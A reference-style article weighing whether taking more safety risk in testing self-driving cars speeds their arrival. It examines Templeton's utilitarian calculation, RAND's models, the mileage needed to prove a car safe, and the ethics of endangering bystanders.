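# Does taking more safety risk in development bring a life-saving technology sooner?

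## What the dispute is about

Safety risk is the chance that testing or early use of a new technology injures people or damages third parties. It is distinct from financial risk, the chance of losing money. Developers of technologies that could prevent many deaths disagree about how much safety risk to accept. The disagreement is sharpest over self-driving cars, because human drivers kill so many people. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, a Second Thoughts essay against proposals to ban the cars, puts the toll at well over one million a year worldwide. Some people think that accepting more risk during development brings the cars into ordinary use sooner and so saves far more people than the testing harms, while others think it makes the cars arrive later.

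### The two claims

The claim that taking more risk brings self-driving cars sooner rests on how their software improves. When a car handles something odd in traffic badly, engineers find the fault and correct it for every car in the fleet. More miles on real roads therefore improve the software faster, which brings forward deployment (the start of ordinary public use, as opposed to testing) and lets the cars replace human drivers in large numbers sooner. A test fleet is small, which limits the harm it can do, while the fleet that eventually replaces human drivers is enormous. Brad Templeton therefore concludes, in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, that caution needs justifying as much as risk does.

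The claim has a mild version and a demanding one. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave the mild version when he defended the early release of Autopilot, driver-assistance software that still needs a human at the wheel. Musk (2016) wrote in *Master Plan, Part Deux* that Autopilot, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, and so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press". If he was right about the safety, release added no danger overall. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, described the demanding version in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). In this version, regulators might allow cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers. Crashes would rise at first, but the cars might reach the human standard sooner than they otherwise would and save more lives in total.

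Those who say that risk causes delay mostly accept that people die when a life-saving technology arrives late, but they deny that taking risks makes it arrive sooner. A team that leaves faults in its software has to repair them later. An accident can lead to a stoppage, a period when a programme is not allowed to test or operate, or chooses not to. It can also set off a backlash, meaning public or political hostility that leads to new limits, lost funding or lost customers. The backlash can cause spillover, which is delay for developers who had no part in the accident. *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that car executives feared premature deployment by one company would set the whole field back by years. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) that self-driving cars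 could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths a year and that Uber's reckless approach did not help.

The same person can hold both views. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves built a model whose results support early introduction, yet Kalra warned in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) that a major backlash "could grind the industry to a halt". Groves told the San Francisco Chronicle, "Maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years" (Said, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, 2017).

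The two sides disagree about the net time gained, which is the time a developer saves by accepting extra risk, minus rework and the expected delay from accidents. That expected delay is hard to estimate because it multiplies a small probability by a long and uncertain delay. Suppose, with invented odds, that shortcuts save six months and add a one-in-twenty chance of an accident that freezes the field for Groves's 20 years. The expected delay is then a year, so the shortcuts lose six months on average, before counting rework. If the freeze lasts only two years, the expected delay is about five weeks, and the shortcuts save almost five months on average before rework. Groves offered the 20 years as a possibility, not as a result of the model, so the answer depends heavily on how long real stoppages and backlashes have lasted.

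Both claims also assume that the technology will save lives. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, disputed this before the US Congress, saying that no independently vetted data yet showed a safety benefit from automated driving (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now claims that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Templeton grants that if the cars never become safer than human drivers, no safety benefit will offset the harm done in developing them.

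By 2026 the claim for speed often appears as an argument about regulation. David Zipper (2026), a sceptic, says it implies that rules which hinder deployment are in effect killing people. That argument is related to, but separate from, the question of safety risk in development, because a developer can want lighter rules and still test with great care.

### Three things that "moving fast" can mean

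A developer can move fast by spending money before it knows whether the product works. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that vaccine makers seldom build large production capacity before a vaccine is shown to work, and that waiting would have added further delay in the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the American vaccine programme, the government took on the financial risk in some cases so that manufacturers could start large-scale production while trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the public would have lost money on unused doses. Every company still gathered initial safety data from a small number of people before it began large human trials, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress.

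A developer can also expose people to a hazard that it knows and manages. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed giving volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately exposing them to the coronavirus. Such a trial might need only about 100 people and could take several months less than a conventional one, which follows thousands of people until enough of them catch the disease naturally. Because volunteers could die, the trial would admit only healthy adults aged 20 to 45, test whether they understood the danger, guarantee them the best available care and isolate them so that they could not infect outsiders. A vaccine that succeeded would then be tested for safety in a field study with at least 3,000 vaccinated people.

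The remaining practice is corner-cutting, which means leaving out or weakening a known safety measure to save time or money. Koopman told Congress that self-driving companies have a "huge incentive to cut corners on safety and bet on getting lucky", because they must hit milestones to win their next round of funding. Even Templeton opposes most corner-cutting. He wants companies to spend money wherever it reduces risk without slowing the work. His example is the safety driver, a trained person in a test car who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Well-funded companies can afford safety drivers, and the drivers' records of these mistakes probably speed up development.

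Few people object to early spending, so its success in the vaccine programme doesn't support taking chances with people's safety. The dispute is about managed hazards and corner-cutting, which are hard to tell apart in practice. Eyal and colleagues note that the first trials of Moderna's vaccine went faster by skipping prior animal testing, which would have added a margin of safety. Whether that was a sensible risk or a cut corner depends on what the animal tests would have caught, which nobody could know beforehand. Developers can exploit this uncertainty. Koopman, in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, sees some truth in the saying that the perfect is the enemy of the good, but finds that people too often use it to excuse the wrong kind of shortcut.

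### The stages of a self-driving car

Developers first test a self-driving car in simulation and on closed tracks. Waymo, for instance, described testing collision avoidance this way in 2023. The developer risks its money, and perhaps its staff on the track, but not the public. Cutting corners at this stage hurts nobody at first, but it lets undiscovered faults reach the road.

Road tests with a safety driver come next, and they endanger both the driver and everyone nearby. A passenger can agree to the risk before getting in, but a cyclist in the next lane cannot. Companies are therefore in essence experimenting on anyone they happen to meet, according to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on the ethics of such testing. The vaccine volunteers are in a very different position, because they consent and the researchers isolate them. The safety driver keeps the hazard under control. Templeton judges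 that a prototype appears to endanger the public less than an ordinary motorist does if its safety driver is good, and endangers it more if the safety driver is poor. Companies that cut corners at this stage typically do so through weak supervision.

In driverless service, no one aboard the car is responsible for driving it. Passengers now depend on the software, as does everyone else on the street, and no one in the car can correct a mistake. A company cuts corners here by removing the safety driver too early or by extending the service to roads the software cannot yet handle.

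Use of the technology then grows until saturation, when it has nearly all the use it will ever have. In Templeton's illustration, use starts at a quarter of one percent of saturation and doubles every year, reaching saturation in nine or ten years. The risk per mile should fall over this period, but the number of miles multiplies, so a modest flaw can affect a great many people. The benefit can also reach a great many, though they may not be the same people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that a sharp rise in deaths among schoolchildren would be unacceptable even if total road deaths fell.

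A company can be at several stages at once, and it can return to an earlier one. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market and went back to testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo continued to offer rides on city streets.

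### A company's date and the technology's date

One company's early launch need not bring the technology to the public sooner, nor need its failure delay it. In October 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless services in five American cities when California suspended its driverless permits after a crash in which one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise’s driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023), but within days it halted driverless operations across the country. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023) that it remained to be seen whether the damage would extend beyond Cruise to the industry. Cruise did not survive, but Waymo continued and by November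 2026 was offering driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, as Potter reports.

Cruise went out of business and never made up the time it lost, but the delay may have been slight for a passenger who can hail a Waymo. Its length is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how fast Waymo would have grown if the Cruise crash had never happened, or if Cruise had stayed in business as a competitor. Koopman testified that prototypes are already on the roads, and that the race that matters to the public is to put safe, reliable cars there at scale.

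The date a technology arrives can mean when it is first deployed or when it is in widespread use, and a delay may not shift both equally. Templeton assumes that a year's delay at the start is roughly a year's delay at the end. In RAND's two published scenarios, self-driving cars either go on sale in 2020 and account for 80 percent of American miles by 2060, or go on sale in 2040 and reach that share by 2070. A 20-year gap at the start thus shrinks to ten years. Templeton and RAND are both making assumptions about adoption, and how much harm a delay does depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

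### Why cars are the main case

Self-driving cars suit the question because the harm they cause can be counted. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which provides a baseline, and federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Several firms also followed different policies at the same time. In 2019, when Tesla was promising full self-driving within months, Waymo, Ford and Cruise had all lengthened their timetables. This is far from a controlled experiment, because there are few firms and they differed in money and engineering as well as in how much risk they accepted. Their policies also changed over time. Cruise was one of the cautious firms in 2019 and lost its driverless permits four years later.

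Nuclear power has a longer history, in which an accident can affect public opinion and policy for decades. Jack Barkenbus, of Vanderbilt University, cites the backlash against nuclear power as a warning to carmakers. He recommends that they start with technology that assists human drivers, even though this delays some of the reduction in deaths. Medicine has formal trial stages and a tradition of consent, and most of its risk falls on patients who want the treatment. The newest evidence comes from incidents and pauses at AI laboratories in 2026. Like carmakers, the laboratories can correct software quickly and can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk, but they have no measure as simple as deaths per mile.

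## How many lives an earlier date would save

Governments count road deaths and estimate how many miles people drive, so we can roughly estimate how many lives an earlier date for self-driving cars would save. Brad Templeton did this in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, and Nidhi Kalra and David Groves did it with a computer model at RAND. Both calculations suggest that a year's delay can lead to more than 10,000 additional American deaths. Neither shows that accepting more safety risk brings the date forward. Templeton assumes that it does, and the RAND study doesn't cover risky testing.

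### Templeton's calculation

Templeton imagines a test car that kills one person every million miles. His figures imply that human drivers kill one person every 80 million miles, so the car is 80 times worse. If a developer drove such cars for 100 million miles, about 100 people would die. The resulting mature car would kill one person every 500 million miles. Over a trillion miles a year, mature cars would kill 2,000 people, whereas human drivers would kill 12,500. Reaching that level of use a year earlier would therefore save 10,500 lives.

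At that rate the cars save 100 lives every three and a half days. A programme that killed 100 people in testing would therefore save more people than it killed if it brought saturation forward by four days. This is why Templeton can claim that even "ridiculously reckless deployment" saves immense numbers of people if it speeds things up. But an accident that delayed the cars by a week would lead to about 200 more deaths, twice as many as the testing caused. The total number of lives saved depends almost entirely on whether the risk brings the date forward or delays it.

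The result depends little on how safe the mature car is. Templeton expects it to be five to ten times safer than a human driver, which would save 10,000 to 11,250 lives per trillion miles. The result depends much more on the size of the fleet while the car is still unsafe. If a company deployed the car that kills one person every million miles, and the fleet drove 2.5 billion miles in its first year, about 2,500 people would die, compared with about 31 if humans had driven those miles. Templeton doesn't propose this. He expects deployment to begin when the car is roughly as safe as a human driver, because engineers correct faults during testing.

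Templeton also says that even Uber's reckless path would produce a massive net saving of lives. That is true compared with never having self-driving cars, but the relevant comparison is with a more careful path to the same cars. He reports that Waymo had driven 10 million miles with one minor at-fault accident and was close to deployment, while Uber had to shut down all its operations after its crash. He thinks Waymo was probably not aggressive enough, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner it could have deployed by taking more risk.

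Templeton's estimates of the lives lost to delay don't quite agree with each other. He estimates that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths, or 27 to 55 a day, but his daily range is 30 to 80, and 80 a day would be 29,200 a year. The difference may come from how much driving he expects self-driving cars to take over. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that Americans drove 3.3 trillion miles in 2024. At Templeton's death rates, self-driving cars would have to do about 58 percent of that driving to save 20,000 lives a year and about 84 percent to save 80 a day.

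He estimates that self-driving cars would save 300,000 to a million lives a year worldwide, and about 1,000 a day outside the United States. A thousand a day is 365,000 a year, close to the bottom of the yearly range. To reach the top of the range, self-driving cars would have to prevent about three-quarters of the 1.3 million road deaths a year that Said reports, so they would have to replace most driving in poor countries as well as rich ones.

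### Why a late start costs a full year of benefits

Templeton thinks a year's delay in introducing self-driving cars matters, even though the fleet replaces few human drivers in its first year. In his growth curve, use starts at 0.25 percent of saturation and doubles every year. If the cars start a year late, their use in each year is what it would have been the year before. The table follows his curve and, for simplicity, lets doubling continue until the tenth year.

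| Year | Use if on time (% of saturation) | Use if a year late (%) | Use lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |

The losses in the last column add up to 100 percent, which is one full year of use at saturation. Only 0.25 percent of the loss falls in the first year, and 84 percent falls in the last three. The people who die because of the delay therefore die years after the decision that caused it, and nobody can identify them.

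The total loss is the same for any growth curve that reaches the same final level, not just yearly doubling, as long as the late start moves the whole curve back by a year. If s(t) is the level of use in year t, the loss is the sum of s(t) − s(t − 1) over all the years, and everything cancels except the final level. Slower growth spreads the same loss over more years.

### RAND's comparison of safety thresholds

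*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares policies on how safe self-driving cars should be before the public may use them. One policy allows the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The others wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer, which some people might call nearly perfect.

The model's documentation, Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), lists what a user has to supply:

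- how much driving would grow without self-driving cars
- how the safety of human-driven cars changes
- when self-driving cars arrive and how widely they spread
- whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at first and later
- whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought

The model uses these inputs to estimate yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. It does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, because the user chooses those assumptions.

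Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND reports that in most of them, introducing the cars sooner saved more lives in the near term. In the long term, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best, and more than half a million additional deaths at worst. Waiting did about as well only when the cars quickly became much safer without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. The result therefore depends on how much the cars improve from being driven on the road.

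In one of RAND's two published scenarios, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, are nearly perfect from the start because regulations require it, and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting 20 years saves 520,000 fewer lives, or 26,000 fewer for each year of delay, which is somewhat above Templeton's yearly range. Nearly perfect cars arrive only five years later in the second scenario, so most of the loss seems to come from people driving themselves for longer rather than from the cars improving more slowly.

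The study's results don't justify reckless testing. Even its most permissive policy allows only cars that are already safer than the average human driver, and the test car in Templeton's illustration falls far short of that standard. The policies also concern ordinary public use, not prototype testing, so a developer could accept all of RAND's results and still put a well-trained safety driver in every test car.

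The 10 percent threshold would also be hard to apply. Kalra told the San Francisco Chronicle that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that level of safety. The margin is so narrow that a regulator who made a small error could approve cars more dangerous than human drivers.

The model's listed inputs don't include public backlash. A user who expects it can enter a later date or slower adoption by hand, but no listed input links a crash in one year to lower use in the next. The finding that waiting never saves lives therefore holds only if early crashes don't delay the cars. Kalra and Groves were aware of this problem, and Kalra concluded that the right answer was probably somewhere between introducing cars that are just better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect.

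RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the work. The report went through peer review.

### Doubts about the assumptions

Templeton's estimate assumes that self-driving cars will become much safer than people. He says that most experts believe they can, but agrees that the calculation should allow for failure. Only extreme doubt about the technology would change the conclusion. If the chance of success were one in ten, introducing the cars a year sooner would save 1,050 lives on average instead of 10,500. A programme that killed 100 people in testing would then have to bring the cars forward by five weeks, rather than four days, to save more people than it killed.

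Proving that automated cars are safe takes a lot of driving because fatal crashes are rare. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calculates that an automated car would have to travel 482 million kilometres (about 300 million miles) without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99 percent confident that it was safer than a human driver. Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner.

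Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis. Waymo is the only operator they know of that has released its mileage for researchers to use. The crash reports that companies must file with the federal government don't include mileage, so outsiders can't use them to calculate crash rates for the other companies.

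Even after accounting for mileage, a fair comparison is difficult because some streets are more dangerous than others. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of one self-driving service in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove in busier areas, where the human rate was more than 30 percent above that average. Comparing the cars with the county average would have made them look too safe at first and too dangerous later. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the like-for-like human baseline among the difficulties that a simple "safer than a human driver" test leaves out.

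A year's delay would lose less than a year of benefits if the cars spread faster after a late start. Templeton thinks this is possible but unlikely. He argues that laws tend to change only after a technology is in use, so a late start delays the legal changes too. He also admits that no one can test the idea, since no one can relaunch a technology such as the smartphone four years later to compare the results. In RAND's late scenario, the cars catch up somewhat, and the initial 20-year gap shrinks to ten years. If late cars made up half the lost time on average, a year's delay would lead to about 5,250 more deaths by Templeton's figures.

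Forecasters often use equations in which the starting date doesn't affect the speed of growth. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), for instance, uses the Bass model, in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others copy them. In this model, a late start moves the whole adoption curve back unless something else makes people adopt faster. Templeton assumes the same, but this result follows from the equation and isn't evidence that real delays work this way.

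His ten-year growth period looks optimistic given how slowly earlier safety equipment spread. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) reports that the share of American vehicles with a given technology usually rises by 2 to 4 percentage points a year. At that pace, a feature takes 25 to 50 years to reach every car. Driverless cars may spread faster because companies mostly run them in commercial fleets and don't have to wait for households to replace their vehicles. But if growth is slow, much of the benefit will arrive decades from now, when human driving may be considerably safer.

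Human driving in the United States has already become much safer. Scanlon and colleagues give 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. Deaths had been rising for three years when Templeton wrote, but they have since fallen. The yearly total went from 42,721 in 2022 to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. The first quarter of 2026 was the 16th in a row with fewer deaths, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). But the improvement has not been steady. The 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles was slightly higher than the 2014 rate of 1.08.

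An earlier date saves fewer lives as human driving gets safer. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would kill 11,000 people in a trillion miles, and Templeton's mature cars would save 9,000 lives over that distance instead of 10,500. If the rate kept falling by about 2 percent a year, its average since 1976, the figure would be closer to 7,000 after ten years.

Other measures could save some of the same lives. In a newspaper article about driverless testing, Hersman and McGehee cite an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that more than 10,000 lives a year would be saved if every vehicle had four existing technologies: lane departure prevention, forward collision mitigation, blind spot detection and adaptive headlights. That is about as many lives as Templeton's trillion miles of self-driving would save. The institute's president, Harkey (2025), estimates in *As Vision Zero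 hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset* that a national speed limit of 65 miles per hour would save 2,083 lives.

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, complain that promoters present fully self-driving cars as the only solution to road deaths, which draws attention away from the alternatives. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, but an earlier date would still have value. A country can both lower its speed limits and introduce self-driving cars. RAND's model also allows for improvements in human driving, because the safety of human-driven cars is one of its inputs. Catching up and better human driving could together cut Templeton's figure by more than half, but a year's delay would still lead to thousands more deaths.

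### People who never agreed to the risk

A large saving in lives doesn't settle whether a developer may endanger people who never agreed to take part. Templeton raises this objection himself, noting that aircraft rarely kill people on the ground and drugs don't kill people who don't take them, whereas a test car can kill a pedestrian. He thinks this difference changes how the public sees the deaths but doesn't change the calculation of lives saved and lost.

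Airbags are a strong precedent for accepting some deaths from a technology that saves many more. They caused 320 deaths up to the start of 2009, according to an estimate that Scanlon and colleagues cite, and saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017, according to federal figures. Early designs were dangerous to some occupants, and manufacturers improved them after they were on sale. But airbags mainly endangered people inside the cars that had them, while a self-driving car also endangers people outside it, who have not consented to the risk.

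The benefits may also go to the wrong people, as in Koopman's example of the schoolchildren. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, drawing on the philosopher Patrick Lin, suggests that society might reject a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died. Templeton answers that many of the people saved later will be pedestrians and cyclists. That may well be true, but it depends on how the cars behave around them, which a total death count doesn't measure.

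Templeton mainly replies that people should judge the risk a developer imposes, not each death separately. Every driver endangers others without asking them, and society lets teenagers drive, although they are much more dangerous than average, because they improve with practice. He thinks people who would refuse to kill a few now to save many later might accept a very slight, short increase in road risk in return for a huge reduction later.

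This argument is persuasive for a prototype with a good safety driver, which Templeton believes is less dangerous to the public than an ordinary car, but much less so for the test car in his calculation. The 100 deaths would add only about a quarter of one percent to the American road toll for 2024, but the risk would be concentrated in the cities where developers test. Anyone who shares a street with that car faces 80 times the danger per mile that an ordinary driver creates.

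Jeff Allen, a reader, commented below the essay that in a working democracy he and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would each have one vote on whether the company's robots could make their mistakes in his neighbourhood. Templeton answered that the people of Arizona elect the government that let the cars in, and that towns which welcome the cars early will be the first to benefit. Elected governments can accept risks for their citizens, as they do when they license drivers. But they need to know how large the risk is, so his answer doesn't apply to a shortcut that a company keeps secret.

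Templeton would give special attention to risks to pedestrians and cyclists, and he suggests making developers pay more for harming bystanders than for harming willing participants. He also writes that a pure utilitarian would welcome anything that brings the cars sooner, "as long as bad PR from incidents does not slow progress more". He thinks the death of a pedestrian, particularly a child, would cause the worst backlash.

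### A formula for net time gained

Templeton's condition can serve as a simple formula, which is this reference's own and comes from none of the sources:

net time gained = G − R − p × D

G is the time that the extra risk saves if nothing goes wrong. R is rework, the time the developer later spends making up for what it skipped. p is the added chance of a serious accident compared with a careful programme. D is the average delay that such an accident causes to the technology as a whole, which may be shorter or longer than the delay to the company responsible.

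Suppose, using invented numbers, that shortcuts save 12 months but add a 30 percent chance of an accident that would delay the technology by 24 months. The expected delay is 0.3 × 24, or 7.2 months, so the shortcuts gain 4.8 months on average if no rework is needed and lose 1.2 months if rework takes six months. In general, shortcuts lose time on average when an accident would cause a delay longer than (G − R) ÷ p, where G is the time the shortcuts save, R is the time spent on rework, and p is the added chance of an accident.

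| Example | G (months) | R (months) | p | D (months) | Net time gained (months) | Break-even D (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rework | 12 | 0 | 0.3 | 24 | 4.8 | 40 |
| Six months of rework | 12 | 6 | 0.3 | 24 | −1.2 | 20 |
| Six months of rework, smaller added chance of an accident | 12 | 6 | 0.1 | 24 | 3.6 | 60 |

By Templeton's figures, each month of delay leads to 875 deaths, if none of the delay is made up later. The shortcuts save about 4,200 lives in the first example and lead to about 1,050 more deaths in the second, not counting anyone who dies in testing. Six months of rework is enough to turn the benefit into a loss. In the third example, the same developer could gain time again by making accidents less likely, as long as the precautions didn't use up the time saved.

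The average delay can be long even when most accidents cause only short delays. If nine accidents in ten delay the technology by six months and the tenth delays it by 20 years, the average is 29.4 months, well above the break-even point of 20 months in the second example. Templeton himself finds the public's reaction very hard to predict. The deaths of several people using Tesla's Autopilot had no apparent effect on the company's sales, but one death stopped Uber's whole programme.

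A company also has reason to use a smaller D than the public would, because it bears its own stoppage but other developers and their future passengers bear much of the spillover. A shortcut can therefore save the company time on average and still make the technology arrive later.

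## What real-world testing teaches, and how much risk it needs

A developer who accepts extra danger in testing hopes to save time, the G in the formula for net time gained. With self-driving cars, that saving would have to come mainly from learning faster on public roads. Road driving improves the software, and no other method fully replaces it. But a developer can do most of the learning with a trained person ready to correct the car, so spending more money can often save as much time as taking more risk.

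### From a mistake to a correction

When a test car handles something badly, engineers replay the recording, find the part of the software that failed, change it, test the new version and send it to the whole fleet. Brad Templeton writes in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* that a team may have a fix within hours, but the fleet may wait days or weeks for it because a hurried release would be risky. Rival developers can often learn from the same mistake, because serious ones happen in public, whereas other drivers hardly ever learn from a human driver's fatal mistake.

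Self-driving software sometimes repeats a mistake, although Templeton says that in theory it never does. He grants that complex software often breaks when engineers try to repair it. In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Another Tesla driver died in Florida in much the same way in March 2019. Tesla had changed its cameras and software in between, so a lesson from the first system may not have carried over to the second. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo's cars kept entering freeway construction zones in 2026 even after the company made changes to stop them.

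Driving more miles helps engineers find faults sooner, but it doesn't speed up the work of understanding each fault, repairing it and checking that the repair works. A team that already has a long list of known faults gains little by finding new ones sooner.

### Why each improvement takes more miles

Templeton suggests that 100,000 miles of testing might make a car fairly competent, that the next step up might take a million more, and the one after that 10 million. The common faults turn up first. In the first 100,000 miles, engineers will see a fault that causes trouble once in 10,000 miles about ten times, but they will probably not see one that causes trouble once in 10 million. Once they have repaired the common faults, only rare ones remain, and the fleet has to drive further to find each one.

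The danger per mile falls as the miles increase. To use invented figures, suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles during the first 100,000 miles, one every 100,000 miles during the next million, and one every million miles during the next 10 million. It makes about ten dangerous mistakes at each stage, although each stage is ten times as long as the one before. Templeton is therefore right that the total danger can grow much more slowly than the mileage, as long as the repairs work.

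The example also suggests that a safety driver is most valuable early in testing. The first 100,000 miles are a hundred times more dangerous per mile than the last 10 million, and at an average of 25 miles per hour, supervising them takes only 4,000 hours.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Driving more miles helps developers find faults and prove that the car is safe, but proving safety takes far longer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how much longer.

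Let F be the human death rate per mile and n the number of miles a self-driving fleet covers without a death. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering that distance without killing anyone. Because F is tiny, this is almost the same as e^(−Fn). A tester who wants confidence C that the car is no more dangerous than a human needs a distance so long that a car with the human death rate would have a chance of only 1 − C of a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

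miles = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher (−ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). That is roughly three times the average distance between deaths when humans drive. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra wrote in a RAND commentary on how safe is safe enough that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

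The required distance depends on how confident the tester wants to be. It is 422 million miles for 99 percent confidence and 64 million for the 50 percent that carmakers sometimes accept for components. (*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* gives 300 million miles for 99 percent confidence, which would fit a higher death rate of about 1.5 per 100 million miles.) The formula also applies only if nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the distance for 95 percent confidence rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

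Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for harder tests and for less serious events:

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
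| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance grows quickly as the car's advantage shrinks. Detecting a 5 percent improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, detecting the 10 percent improvement under RAND's most permissive policy would take about 51 billion miles. All Americans together drive roughly that far in six days, but a small test fleet could never reach it.

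Templeton rejects these distances as a condition for deployment, and says the RAND work "incorrectly claims" that a developer has to drive billions of miles to prove a car safe. He fears that people will use such figures to delay the cars until someone finds a way to prove them safe. He would let a company deploy a car that is "probably safe" if the company accepts liability for any harm the car does.

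Templeton's objection is stronger against a regulator who required 275 million miles of driving before deployment than against Kalra and Paddock, who never proposed the distance as a standard. A company can drive that far in a reasonable time only with a large fleet, so such a rule could prevent deployment altogether. Kalra made the same point in 2016, when she called widespread deployment the true test. She and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove a car safe, and they recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Their arithmetic is correct. Templeton's alternative, liability, compensates victims only after they are hurt, and a claim that a car is "probably safe" needs some evidence that outsiders can check.

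Some of that evidence can come from ordinary crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, pointed out that about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to compare crash rates. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. This is a sensible way to get an early warning, but it works less well for pedestrians, whom seat belts and airbags don't protect. It would also miss a car that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a person at high speed. The million-mile figure also assumes no crashes, whereas Google's test cars had 11 in their first 1.3 million miles, most of them minor.

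### How much of the learning needs public danger

A developer can learn from driving without exposing the public to every mistake the software makes. It can test in simulation, run the software in the background while a human drives, or let the software drive supervised by a safety driver.

Simulation puts nobody in danger and lets engineers repeat a rare event as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. No developer could run such a test on a real street. But engineers can simulate only situations they know about or can imagine, and they have to guess how other people would react. Templeton expects simulators to improve, and argues that waiting for them would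 delay the cars.

In silent running, a person drives and the software records what it would have done. An anonymous reader of Templeton's essay suggested using it to check whether a car brakes for obstacles that aren't there, because it is at least as easy as letting the software drive and much safer. A fleet can also record rare events this way at no extra risk. The method is weaker at showing consequences. For example, if the software would have braked and the human didn't, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

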